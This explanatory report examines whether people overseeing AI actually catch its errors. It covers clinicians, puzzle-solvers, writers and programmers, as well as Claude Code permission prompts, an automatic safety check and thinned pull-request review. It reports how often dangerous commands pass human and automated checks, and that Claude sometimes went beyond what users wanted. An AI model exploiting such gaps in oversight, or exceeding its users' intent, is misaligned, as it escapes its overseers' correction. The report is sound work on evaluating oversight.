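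The AI misled clinicians most often when it was unsure, although they could see its confidence and the researchers had warned them about low-confidence answers. The researchers estimated the effect of hiding the AI's answer on the 16 scans where it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. Clinicians would be misled 77 times instead of 132 and would lose only 27 of the 833 corrections, and their total errors would fall from 290 to 265. The benefit would probably be smaller on new scans, because the researchers chose the 16 scans using the same data they used to estimate it.

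Without a comparison group, researchers may blame an AI for errors that physicians would have made anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which an AI suggested diagnoses during simulated consultations. Physicians could see the suggestions in 140 consultations, while in the other 120 the AI still made suggestions but nobody saw them. The AI was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations, so its accuracy alone was about 62 percent.

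Physicians' first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent) when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40 percent) when they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). If the physicians who saw the suggestion would have made the same errors 40 percent of the time without it, about 21 of their 29 matching diagnoses would have happened anyway.

### Whether the clinician or the AI answers first

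Clinicians kept their own answers in most of the studies where they had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. They were easier to mislead in the mammogram experiment, where they had the suggestion while deciding. The timing of the suggestion may explain part of the difference.

A clinician who answers first examines the whole case without knowing the AI's answer. If the AI's answer then differs from hers, she has to admit a mistake to follow it. Campagner and colleagues call the tendency to stick with a wrong first answer "self-anchoring bias." If she sees the AI's answer first, she examines the case with a diagnosis already in mind. She may look mainly for signs that support it and never form an answer of her own, so she has no disagreement to resolve. We therefore expect people who answer first to accept less of the AI's advice, both good and bad.

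The two knee studies fit this pattern. In the one where radiologists answered first, they followed the AI's correct advice 16 percent of the time when their own answer was wrong. In the crossover study, clinicians saw the AI's answer from the start, and when it was correct, they got right 97 percent of the scans they had misread on their own. But the studies used different clinicians and different AIs, one simulated and one real, so the difference can't all be attributed to when the AI's answer was shown.

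A 2022 experiment gives more direct evidence because it varied when 19 veterinary radiologists saw the AI's answer. Those who had to enter a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. This is consistent with the argument above, but the sample was small and the X-rays were of animals.

Which order gives the better score depends on who is usually right when the clinician and the AI disagree. In the study of bleeding risk, the AI was right in 1,025 of the disagreements and the clinicians in 485. The clinicians accepted 37 percent of the AI's right answers and 15 percent of its wrong ones, and the team scored 78 percent. If seeing the AI's answer first had raised those shares to 90 and 60 percent, the team would have scored about 84 percent, slightly above the AI's 83. But when the clinicians were right and the AI was wrong, they would have kept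 their answer only 40 percent of the time, instead of 85 percent. A hospital that cared only about the score would show the AI's answer first, even though its clinicians would then catch fewer than half as many of the AI's errors.

To protect clinicians' judgment, Campagner and colleagues suggest designs that slow people down, such as asking for a diagnosis before showing the AI's. All seven studies they analyzed already did this, and the human-AI team still failed to beat the AI in four of them, mainly because clinicians rejected correct advice. Answering first may reduce overreliance on the AI, but it is likely to make underreliance worse.

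Answering before seeing the AI's decision doesn't completely remove overreliance. In a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave an answer before and after seeing the AI's decision and a heat map of the image. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the drop was 9.6 points.

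## Evidence from writing and reasoning tasks

Clinicians in the seven diagnosis studies had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Outside such studies, people usually choose whether to ask a chatbot, and many ask before they have an answer of their own. In puzzle experiments that worked this way, people who consulted the chatbot accepted most of its wrong answers. Evidence about writing is older and more limited, partly because drafts aren't simply right or wrong.

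### A chatbot that was wrong on purpose

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave's combined analysis of their three experiments covers 1,372 people and 9,593 answers.

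Each person solved seven puzzles. Some people had a chatbot running GPT-4o (a 2024 model) beside the puzzle and could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others consulted one on just over half of the puzzles.

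| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Chatbot's answer followed, when consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

People with the chatbot scored 25 points higher than people without it when it was right, and 14 points lower (15 in the paper's abstract) when it was wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender," meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

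Accounts of this research give different figures for how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. The 79.8 percent figure comes from the laboratory experiment alone. The figure for all three experiments is 73.2 percent, which includes people the researchers paid for right answers, who followed fewer wrong ones. Shaw said "over 80%" in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. All of these figures exclude puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot.

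They also overstate how much harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, and people without a chatbot got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong. People consulted the chatbot on 53 percent of the puzzles where it was wrong, and it can have affected only those. A 14-point drop in accuracy across all the puzzles where it was wrong therefore means a drop of about 27 points on the ones where they consulted it. So roughly a third of the wrong answers people accepted were errors they would have avoided alone.

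We calculate that people who had the chatbot solved about 51 percent of the puzzles overall. The chatbot alone would score 50 percent, since it was right on half of them, and people without it solved 46 percent. The team did about as well as the AI alone, although people worked without the chatbot on nearly half of the puzzles. If they had used a chatbot that was right 90 percent of the time just as rarely, they would have solved only about 67 percent. The same people can consult a chatbot too rarely and accept too much of what it tells them.

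Shaw and Nave classify a person as surrendering when she consults the chatbot and follows its wrong answer. If she rejects that answer and finds the right one, they classify her as using the AI to support her own reasoning. They therefore infer how she reasoned from whether her answer was correct. A person who worked through the puzzle, made the same tempting error and then agreed with the chatbot is counted as having surrendered. Someone who copied a right answer without reading the puzzle is not. The experiment shows that people accepted wrong answers, but it is weaker evidence that they had stopped thinking.

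### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one randomly placed puzzle, which measured how well they did alone. On that puzzle, time pressure lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Under time pressure, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3 percent of puzzles when it was right but only 12.1 percent when it was wrong.

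Hurried people followed wrong answers about as often as people with no time limit (72 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent). But in the combined analysis, people under time pressure who got a wrong answer from the chatbot went on to find the right one only 6.2 percent of the time, about 12 percentage points less than others did.

The third experiment tested whether people would check more if they had a reason to. About half of the 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The others received no bonus or feedback.

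| Puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0 to 42.3 percent, and lowered the share of its right answers they rejected from 12.4 to 7.8 percent. So people got better at telling which answers to reject, rather than just more suspicious of the chatbot. By the earlier arithmetic, they need this skill to beat the AI.

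That still wouldn't be enough with a good AI. Suppose people consult a chatbot on 100 puzzles and it is right on 90. At the rates for people without pay or feedback, they would spoil about 11 right answers and fix at most 2 wrong ones, for a score of about 81. At the rates for people with both, they would spoil 7 and fix at most 4, for a score of about 87, still below the chatbot's 90. Their overrides would raise the score only if the chatbot were right less than about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for the people without pay or feedback. (This assumes that people would treat a better chatbot the same way, and they would probably reject fewer of its answers.)

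The table also shows that pay and feedback helped people most when they worked alone. With a wrong chatbot answer, people who had pay and feedback scored about 19 points lower than when working alone, and the others scored about 12 points lower. The paid group had more right answers to lose because it did better alone. Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Feedback may have mattered a lot, since it let people find out that the chatbot was often wrong.

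*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who got AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned a reward. The researchers wrote questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, and they say the effect may differ when advice is usually right.

The same limit applies to the puzzles. Chatbots are rarely wrong half the time without ever sounding unsure, and participants weren't warned that this one was. People might check a more reliable chatbot even less, but they would have far fewer errors to accept. The stakes were also small. A wrong answer didn't put anyone's job at risk, and the people in the third experiment were online workers earning cents for each answer. Shaw and Nave point out that they observed one session and one kind of reasoning, so the experiments can't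 show whether people learn to spot a chatbot's mistakes as they use it more.

### What editing added to ChatGPT's drafts

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) had graders mark ChatGPT's raw drafts and the texts people produced with and without its help. They used GPT-3.5, so their results are dated.

In early 2023, several hundred college-educated professionals recruited online, including marketers, grant writers and managers, took part in an experiment. Each person did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email, and could earn up to $14 in bonuses for quality. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT and learned that they could use it for the second one. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

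ChatGPT cut the average task time from 27 minutes to about 16 and raised grades by 0.45 standard deviations. But people who used it got about the same grades as ChatGPT's raw output, which the graders had also marked.

The share of people who submitted ChatGPT's text unedited differs between two versions of Noy and Zhang's paper. It is 68 percent in the March 2023 draft, which had 444 participants. In the later manuscript, which had 453, 33 percent submitted the first output unedited and 53 percent edited it first. Both versions' figures are self-reported. The activity records, which the researchers collected every minute, are more consistent. In both versions, people were active for only about three minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text. Noy and Zhang describe most of the edits as superficial, such as filling in a placeholder or rearranging a sentence.

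People who spent longer on the text after pasting it didn't get better grades. Offering an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7 didn't change how much time people saved. If editing couldn't raise the grade, skipping it was sensible, and the experiment gives no reason to think that trying harder would have helped.

This may be because the tasks called for clear, fairly generic prose and didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Noy and Zhang chose them partly because fact-checking every submission would have been too expensive. A marketer who knows which customers are angry about a late delivery can improve a press release in ways these graders couldn't reward. In a follow-up two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful to them, mostly because it lacked this kind of knowledge.

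Small improvements would also have been hard to detect. Two evaluators' grades for the same text had a correlation of only 0.44. Averaging three evaluators' grades, as Noy and Zhang did, still leaves about 30 percent of the variation as noise. So the experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from editing, but it could have missed a small one.

Noy and Zhang's result is consistent with the more encouraging figures for creative tasks in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, because a person can add more to a piece of writing when the task needs something the AI doesn't have.

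### Advertisements and legal research

In the Fortune article *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, Kahn (2025) discussed two more recent studies and concluded that an AI often does best alone. Neither study tested a person checking or editing an AI's work.

In the advertising study, Hyesoo Lee, Anindya Ghose and two colleagues compared visual ads made by human experts, the same ads modified by AI, and ads made entirely by AI. According to NYU Stern's November 2025 summary, *The AI Advertising Paradox*, the ads made entirely by AI got up to 19 percent more clicks than the experts' ads, while modifying the experts' ads with AI brought no significant improvement. Kahn makes the stronger claim that the modified ads did worse than the originals. An earlier abstract by the same researchers, *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024),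 reports only that the modified ads did not do better.

In the mixed condition, the person worked first and the AI second. The AI gained little from the human starting point, and NYU Stern says having to work within an existing design held it back. Kahn says the researchers should have tested the reverse order, in which a person approves or edits an AI's ad. He also cites a study in which doctors who gave a second opinion on ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than either doctors or ChatGPT alone, while results were worse when ChatGPT gave the second opinion.

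Other studies also find that AI can match or beat people at making ads. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), ads by language models did as well as experts' ads when both were written for a particular personality type, and better when they used general persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports that images from a specially designed AI system beat those from both human designers and an AI optimized only for looks. If an AI's ads are better than a designer's, the designer's changes are more likely to make them worse, for the same reason that a less accurate doctor's overrides tend to make results worse. But comparing AI with people can't show whether a good designer knows which changes to make.

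The legal study has a similar gap, since it gives no score for lawyers working with AI. *VLAIR*, from the evaluation company Vals AI, compared lawyers' answers to 200 questions about U.S. law with those of ChatGPT and three specialized legal products. The lawyers, who could use digital search tools, scored 69 percent, ChatGPT scored 74 percent, and the specialized products scored 76 to 78 percent. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) says that the lawyers represented traditional manual research. Critics also faulted the study for leaving out several of the most widely used legal products.

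Law firms already have lawyers check AI drafts, an arrangement the study didn't test. Chris Kercher, a litigator at Quinn Emanuel, told Kahn that at his firm Claude drafts legal memos, and junior lawyers then check the facts and citations and edit the text. He thinks senior lawyers get the most from AI because they can quickly judge whether an argument would work in front of a particular judge. That is one lawyer's impression, and Vals AI's scores can't show whether such checking improves the answers.

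### Why unedited text is hard to interpret

When a doctor approves an AI's diagnosis, a researcher can later find out whether it was right. Over enough patients, the errors the doctor let through show how well she was checking. A press release has no correct answer to compare it with. A writer who submits ChatGPT's draft unchanged may have read it closely and found it good, or may not have read it, and the draft gets the same grade either way.

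Edits are ambiguous too, because a rewritten sentence may be better, worse or just different. Counting correcting and harmful overrides therefore requires grading the text before and after the changes, and the result depends on the graders. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), ad text by human-AI teams got higher AI ratings than ad text by pairs of people. The researchers thought this unsurprising because the teams had worked with an AI model. In a real campaign on X, with nearly 5 million views, people didn't watch the human-AI ads any longer than the others.

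Writers who start from an AI's draft also leave no record of what they would have written. Noy and Zhang had that record for one group, who wrote their first text without ChatGPT. After the second task, participants in this group saw that text again and could replace it or edit it with ChatGPT. In the later manuscript, 19 percent replaced their text and 17 percent used ChatGPT to edit it, so nearly two thirds left it alone. Some may have preferred their own work, and others may just have wanted to finish, but the result suggests that people who have already done the work treat an AI's version differently from people who haven't.

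One measure of a person's contribution is the share of the AI's text that remains in the final version, which is easy to calculate when the evaluator has both texts. But suppose two people each receive a 500-word memo from an AI. One checks every figure against the accounts and corrects the single wrong number, keeping 99.8 percent of the words. The other rephrases 200 words without checking anything, keeping 60 percent. By this measure, the second person contributed far more, even though only the first corrected an error. A very high share across hundreds of documents is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove on its own that nobody read them.

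Time spent after the draft arrives is a better sign of effort, and it revealed the three minutes of editing in Noy and Zhang's data. But the people who spent longer got no better grades, so more effort doesn't necessarily mean improvement. Noy and Zhang also compared the final text with the AI's raw draft, which measures improvement directly.

None of these measures counts decisions a person made before the AI wrote anything. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) is an attempt to measure how much the AI contributed to the goals of a piece of work. In one part of the study, evaluators imagine being teaching assistants for a machine learning course. Two students have used a language model for the same assignment and got the same score, and the evaluators read each student's exchanges with the model before judging the students. One participant elsewhere in the study said that the chatbot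 had spared her the work of finding options, so she could think about which ones suited her goal. If she then accepted its text word for word, the share of AI text retained would be 100 percent, even though she had made the most important choice.

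## Evidence from coding

Code is easier to judge than a press release because a programmer can run it and see whether it works. Coding tools also record who approved what, and when, so researchers can study thousands of approval decisions. But these records don't show how careful each approval was.

A person can approve a coding agent's work at two points. The first is while the agent is working. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and approving the wrong command could lose data or expose a password. The second is after the code is finished, when the programmer submits the changes as a pull request and a colleague reviews them before anyone merges them into the shared code. A reviewer who approves a bad pull request lets a defect into the product.

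### How often users approve an agent's actions

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), puts the figure at 97 percent and announces that an automatic check will replace these requests by default on several subscription plans. Anthropic thinks many users have stopped paying attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* treats the 93 percent figure as an admission that human approval doesn't work.

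An approval rate can't show by itself how well people check an agent's requests, because a good checker approves nearly all requests when nearly all are harmless. If 3 percent of the requests were harmful and a user refused exactly those, she would approve 97 percent and be a perfect checker. The automatic check, a separate AI that decides whether an action is safe, wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions in a test. To judge human checkers, we need to know what share of the harmful requests they refuse.

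The August post has other figures that are better evidence of users' attention. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting a task, so they don't approve everything it proposes. A plan is one decision about the whole job, and the user knows what she wanted, whereas permission requests can come dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of something else. But a user may reject a plan only because she would prefer a different one, so the 39 percent isn't a count of errors caught.

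About half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets it run some commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. The 97 percent excludes actions that ran without a request. If the least careful users are the ones who switch requests off, the people who still receive them are more careful than average.

Automatic approval becomes more common with experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study of its users, as CFA UK summarizes it, found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching the work and stepping in, which could be the better way to supervise. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy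 in practice* (2026) cautions that some of the increase may just be people adjusting the tool to their taste, since manual approval was the default setting at the time.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a harmful request. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

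The published counts are enough to work out how often the testers and the check caught the same commands.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Placing the testers behind the automatic check, so that either could stop a command, would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent (943 commands). The gain would have been small because the testers refused only 5 percent of the commands the check missed, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked.

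Testers refused about 17 percent of requests early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. That looks like fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

Real users may do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had no files to lose. The testers had little reason to look closely, based on the earlier calculation of what a check is worth. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing, and it didn't report in its post how often the testers refused harmless requests.

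The automatic check is weaker on less obvious cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some of the 52 were in the test set because an employee had refused the action, so people catch some of these errors while doing their own work. Anthropic wrote then that switching to the automatic check is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action.

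Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't clearly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

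The best evidence on the second approval point comes from one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI had written about 90 percent of them by the end, according to the company's own labels. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

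Review changed much more than the merge rate did.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, called reverts, fell slightly.

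The code may have been as good as before, giving reviewers no more reason to reject it. Or reviewers may have kept approving at nearly the old rate because they were checking less carefully. The merge rate would stay high in either case, so He et al. put more weight on what happened after merging.

Those results weakly favor the first reading. In the week after merging an AI-written pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than after merging other code. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so the extra fixes probably reflect a busier author rather than worse code. However, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while new features grew 2.1 times. Without the company's bug reports, He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI code. They conclude that quality didn't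 drop suddenly but that hidden problems remain possible, because a defect leads to a revert or a quick fix only if someone notices it soon.

The reviewers' workload supports the second reading. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. We estimate from the table that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, close to the growth in reviewers. So each reviewer seems to have commented about as much as before, while much more code went through without any comment. Scrutiny per pull request could therefore fall without any reviewer becoming lazier.

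A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully and found nothing to add. Human review may also have thinned out while the code stayed about as good. If so, either the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or the lost human reviews had not been preventing many reverts. In both cases, the people who stopped reviewing had been adding little that these measures could detect.

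### What the review times can settle

After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to being merged or closed than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9 percent more human comments and were about as likely to get a human review. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers approved AI code with little scrutiny while examining other code properly.

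Comparing AI-written pull requests with others from the same month doesn't show whether reviewers have become less careful over time. If they had become less careful with all code equally, the two groups would still look similar.

The review times also don't measure how long reviewers spend reading. They start when the first human review arrives, so if a reviewer reads for an hour and then approves, that hour falls in the earlier period between submission and first review, which also includes nights, weekends and time spent waiting in line. A reviewer who approves after a glance could have the same recorded times.

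The data show that reviewers were overloaded. Among pull requests that got written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because it let more pull requests skip human review, not because people reviewed faster.

Studies of other projects also find that many AI-assisted changes get little human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79 percent of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. A project with only one active developer may have nobody else to review changes, so the lack of review isn't necessarily carelessness.

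*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Pull requests with traces of AI were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other code.

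When people do review AI code, they may spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review than human-written code. This is compatible with the open-source figure, because the analysis would not include code that nobody reviewed.

### Faults in code under review

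Planting bugs would test more directly how carefully reviewers read. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. Labels described the author as a junior or a principal engineer, and as having used AI or not. The author's seniority biased the reviews, but the AI label didn't. The three pieces with bugs came from earlier research on code review, and the only piece an AI wrote for the study had no planted bugs. So the experiment tests whether people treat code differently when they believe AI helped write it, but not whether they catch an AI's own mistakes.

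The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer to that. Even before they saw how their solutions performed, programmers fixed 28 percent of the hidden defects in an agent's code. That is about twice the share of testers who refused the dangerous command, perhaps because the programmers were responsible for a finished piece of work, while the testers were answering one request among many. But the programmers were checking code they had asked an agent to write, which isn't the same as reviewing a colleague's pull request.

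Most pull requests at He and colleagues' company also got an AI review, which could help people find faults or distract them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers worked with reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. The reviews had redirected their attention, so a person who reads code after an AI has reviewed it may look mainly at the parts the AI flagged.

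### Tasks chosen because the AI fails

CentaurEval, the programming benchmark introduced earlier, is the clearest case in coding where the person's contribution is necessary. Each of the 45 participants did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running Claude Sonnet 4. People with AI solved 28 of 90 attempts (31 percent), compared with 17 of 90 (19 percent) for people alone and under 1 percent for the AI alone. The gain over people alone is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), but the breakdown by difficulty rests on very few attempts.

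| Tasks solved, out of 30 | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11 | 13 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Hard | 2 | 7 |

Luo and colleagues recruited only East Asian students and recent graduates, so professional programmers might do better in either condition. About half of the participants reported switching to a fundamentally different approach that the AI had suggested, rather than just correcting its work. Since the AI passed hardly any tasks by itself, the participants must have contributed partly by choosing among its ideas and making them work.

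The AI-alone tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all available in Copilot in July 2025. With ten attempts at each task, the best model passed 3.11 percent, or 4.22 percent when a researcher fixed purely procedural failures.

In one of the hard tasks, the programmer gets a list of customer transactions and has to examine every run of a given length, find the most common values in it, and add up all their occurrences. If the run is 5, 5, 8, 8, 3 and the task asks for the two most common values, the answer is 26. The program also has to be fast on long lists. This is a fairly ordinary programming exercise, but Luo and colleagues deliberately made the full description wordy so that a language model would struggle to interpret it. A model that got better at reading long, vague instructions could overcome this difficulty without getting better at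 programming.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model, and that AI may later solve some of their tasks alone. The newest models they tested are from July 2025, and they couldn't include GPT-5 because Copilot's agent mode didn't yet support it. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. He and colleagues say people saw the first two as a step change in coding at the time. A model that passed a third of the tasks alone would outscore the 2025 teams, though people would probably do better with that model too.

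Updating the benchmark could hide how far AI had caught up. Luo and colleagues kept only task templates that leading models of 2025 almost always failed. Applying the same rule to newer models would remove the tasks that AI had learned to do, so the AI-alone score would stay near zero however good the models became. The share of the original 45 templates that newer models still almost always fail would be a better measure of how long people remain necessary.

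## How to tell whether the person adds anything

Suppose two doctors, Ames and Boyd, each diagnose 100 patients with the help of an AI that gets 92 of the diagnoses right. Ames approves every diagnosis. Boyd overrides eight, correcting four of the AI's errors and replacing four correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Both teams score 92, the same as the AI alone.

The two doctors need different help. Ames would have to start forming his own view of the patients, and if it proved worthless, the hospital could give him other work. Boyd already finds half of the AI's errors. She would score 96 if she knew which four of her overrides to drop, so urging her to look harder wouldn't fix her problem.

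### Scoring the AI on the same cases

To compare a team with the AI alone, an evaluator needs the correct answer and the AI's answer for every case the team handled. The AI's answer has to be the one the doctor saw, because a language model can answer the same question differently the next time. Ferrario and colleagues point out that the comparison works only afterwards, since nobody has the correct answers while the doctor is deciding.

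When people work with more than one AI, the evaluator can compare the team with a stricter baseline than a single AI's score. This baseline is the score from picking the best AI answer to each question, which someone who only chose between the AIs' answers couldn't beat. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), it was about three quarters right, while a randomly chosen AI got a little over half right. Question-answering teams got 81.7 percent right, which suggests that people sometimes supplied a right answer that no AI had given, although only 7.7 percent of final answers differed from both AI responses.

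### Counting overrides

If the evaluator also has the team's final answers, she can count overrides. Ames never overrode the AI, while Boyd did so eight times, correcting four errors and introducing four. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, advises organizations to log when a reviewer challenges or overrides an automated decision, and what the reviewer considered.

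A doctor who is sometimes wrong when working alone would probably disagree with the AI now and then, if only by mistake. A long run without overrides is therefore suspicious, though it doesn't prove that Ames never looked.

Override counts can also miss a person's contribution when she spots a problem but doesn't fix it herself. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes one person working with several AI agents at an X-ray facility. The researchers recorded who introduced, caught and fixed each error. The person caught 18, 8 and 18 percent of the corrected errors in three experiments but made only one fix. Once, the person noticed that the measurements stayed on a 0.05 mm grid although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm. An agent then corrected the code, so a log of who changed the work would have shown only the agent's contribution.

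### Recording the person's answer first

Suppose the hospital asks Ames for his own diagnosis before he sees the AI's, and he disagrees with the AI about 20 patients. If he is right about seven of them, he has useful knowledge that goes unused when he approves the AI's diagnoses. If he is right about none, he loses nothing by approving them.

Asking Ames for his own answer before showing him the AI's changes what the hospital is measuring, because people who have committed to an answer tend to keep it. He might start overriding the AI during the test and stop when it ends. The evaluator can instead collect his solo answers in a separate session, weeks before or after the assisted one. That doubles the work, and some differences between the sessions will come from Ames changing his mind about the same scan.

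### Planting errors

An evaluator who controls what the AI shows can insert wrong answers and count how many the person catches. The UK Information Commissioner's Office suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check that human review is meaningful. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways to test human oversight under the EU's AI Act. A checklist would confirm, for example, that the system has a stop button and that the overseer knows people tend to trust AI too much, but an overseer who adds nothing could still pass it. An empirical test would measure whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

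The result depends heavily on which errors the evaluator plants. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, but the rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. With different tasks, the same programmers could have seemed more or less careful.

An error can also be too well hidden to test whether people are paying attention. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) included an attention test in the AI's explanations, and participants didn't catch it. Yet their accuracy rose from 65.5 percent before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3 percent afterwards, so they must have used the AI's help to some extent. The researchers concluded that they had designed the test badly.

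Even a fair test of attention may be a poor predictor of the final result. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested single lines of code, including some planted lines that didn't fit, such as one that counts down where the program should count up. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of the planted ones (a correlation of 0.73), partly because a student who accepts everything accepts those too. But accepting planted lines correlated only weakly with how well the finished program worked (−0.17). A student can accept a bad line and repair it after running the code.

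An evaluator who plants errors must also include right answers and count how many the person rejects. Otherwise, someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, people may check more than they normally would, because each check is more likely to find an error.

### Measuring time and effort

The time a person spends is easy to record, but it is an imperfect measure of what they add. Ames probably spends a few seconds on each patient, and Boyd spends minutes. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that gap must be time spent on the repair, so it partly reflects success instead of predicting it.

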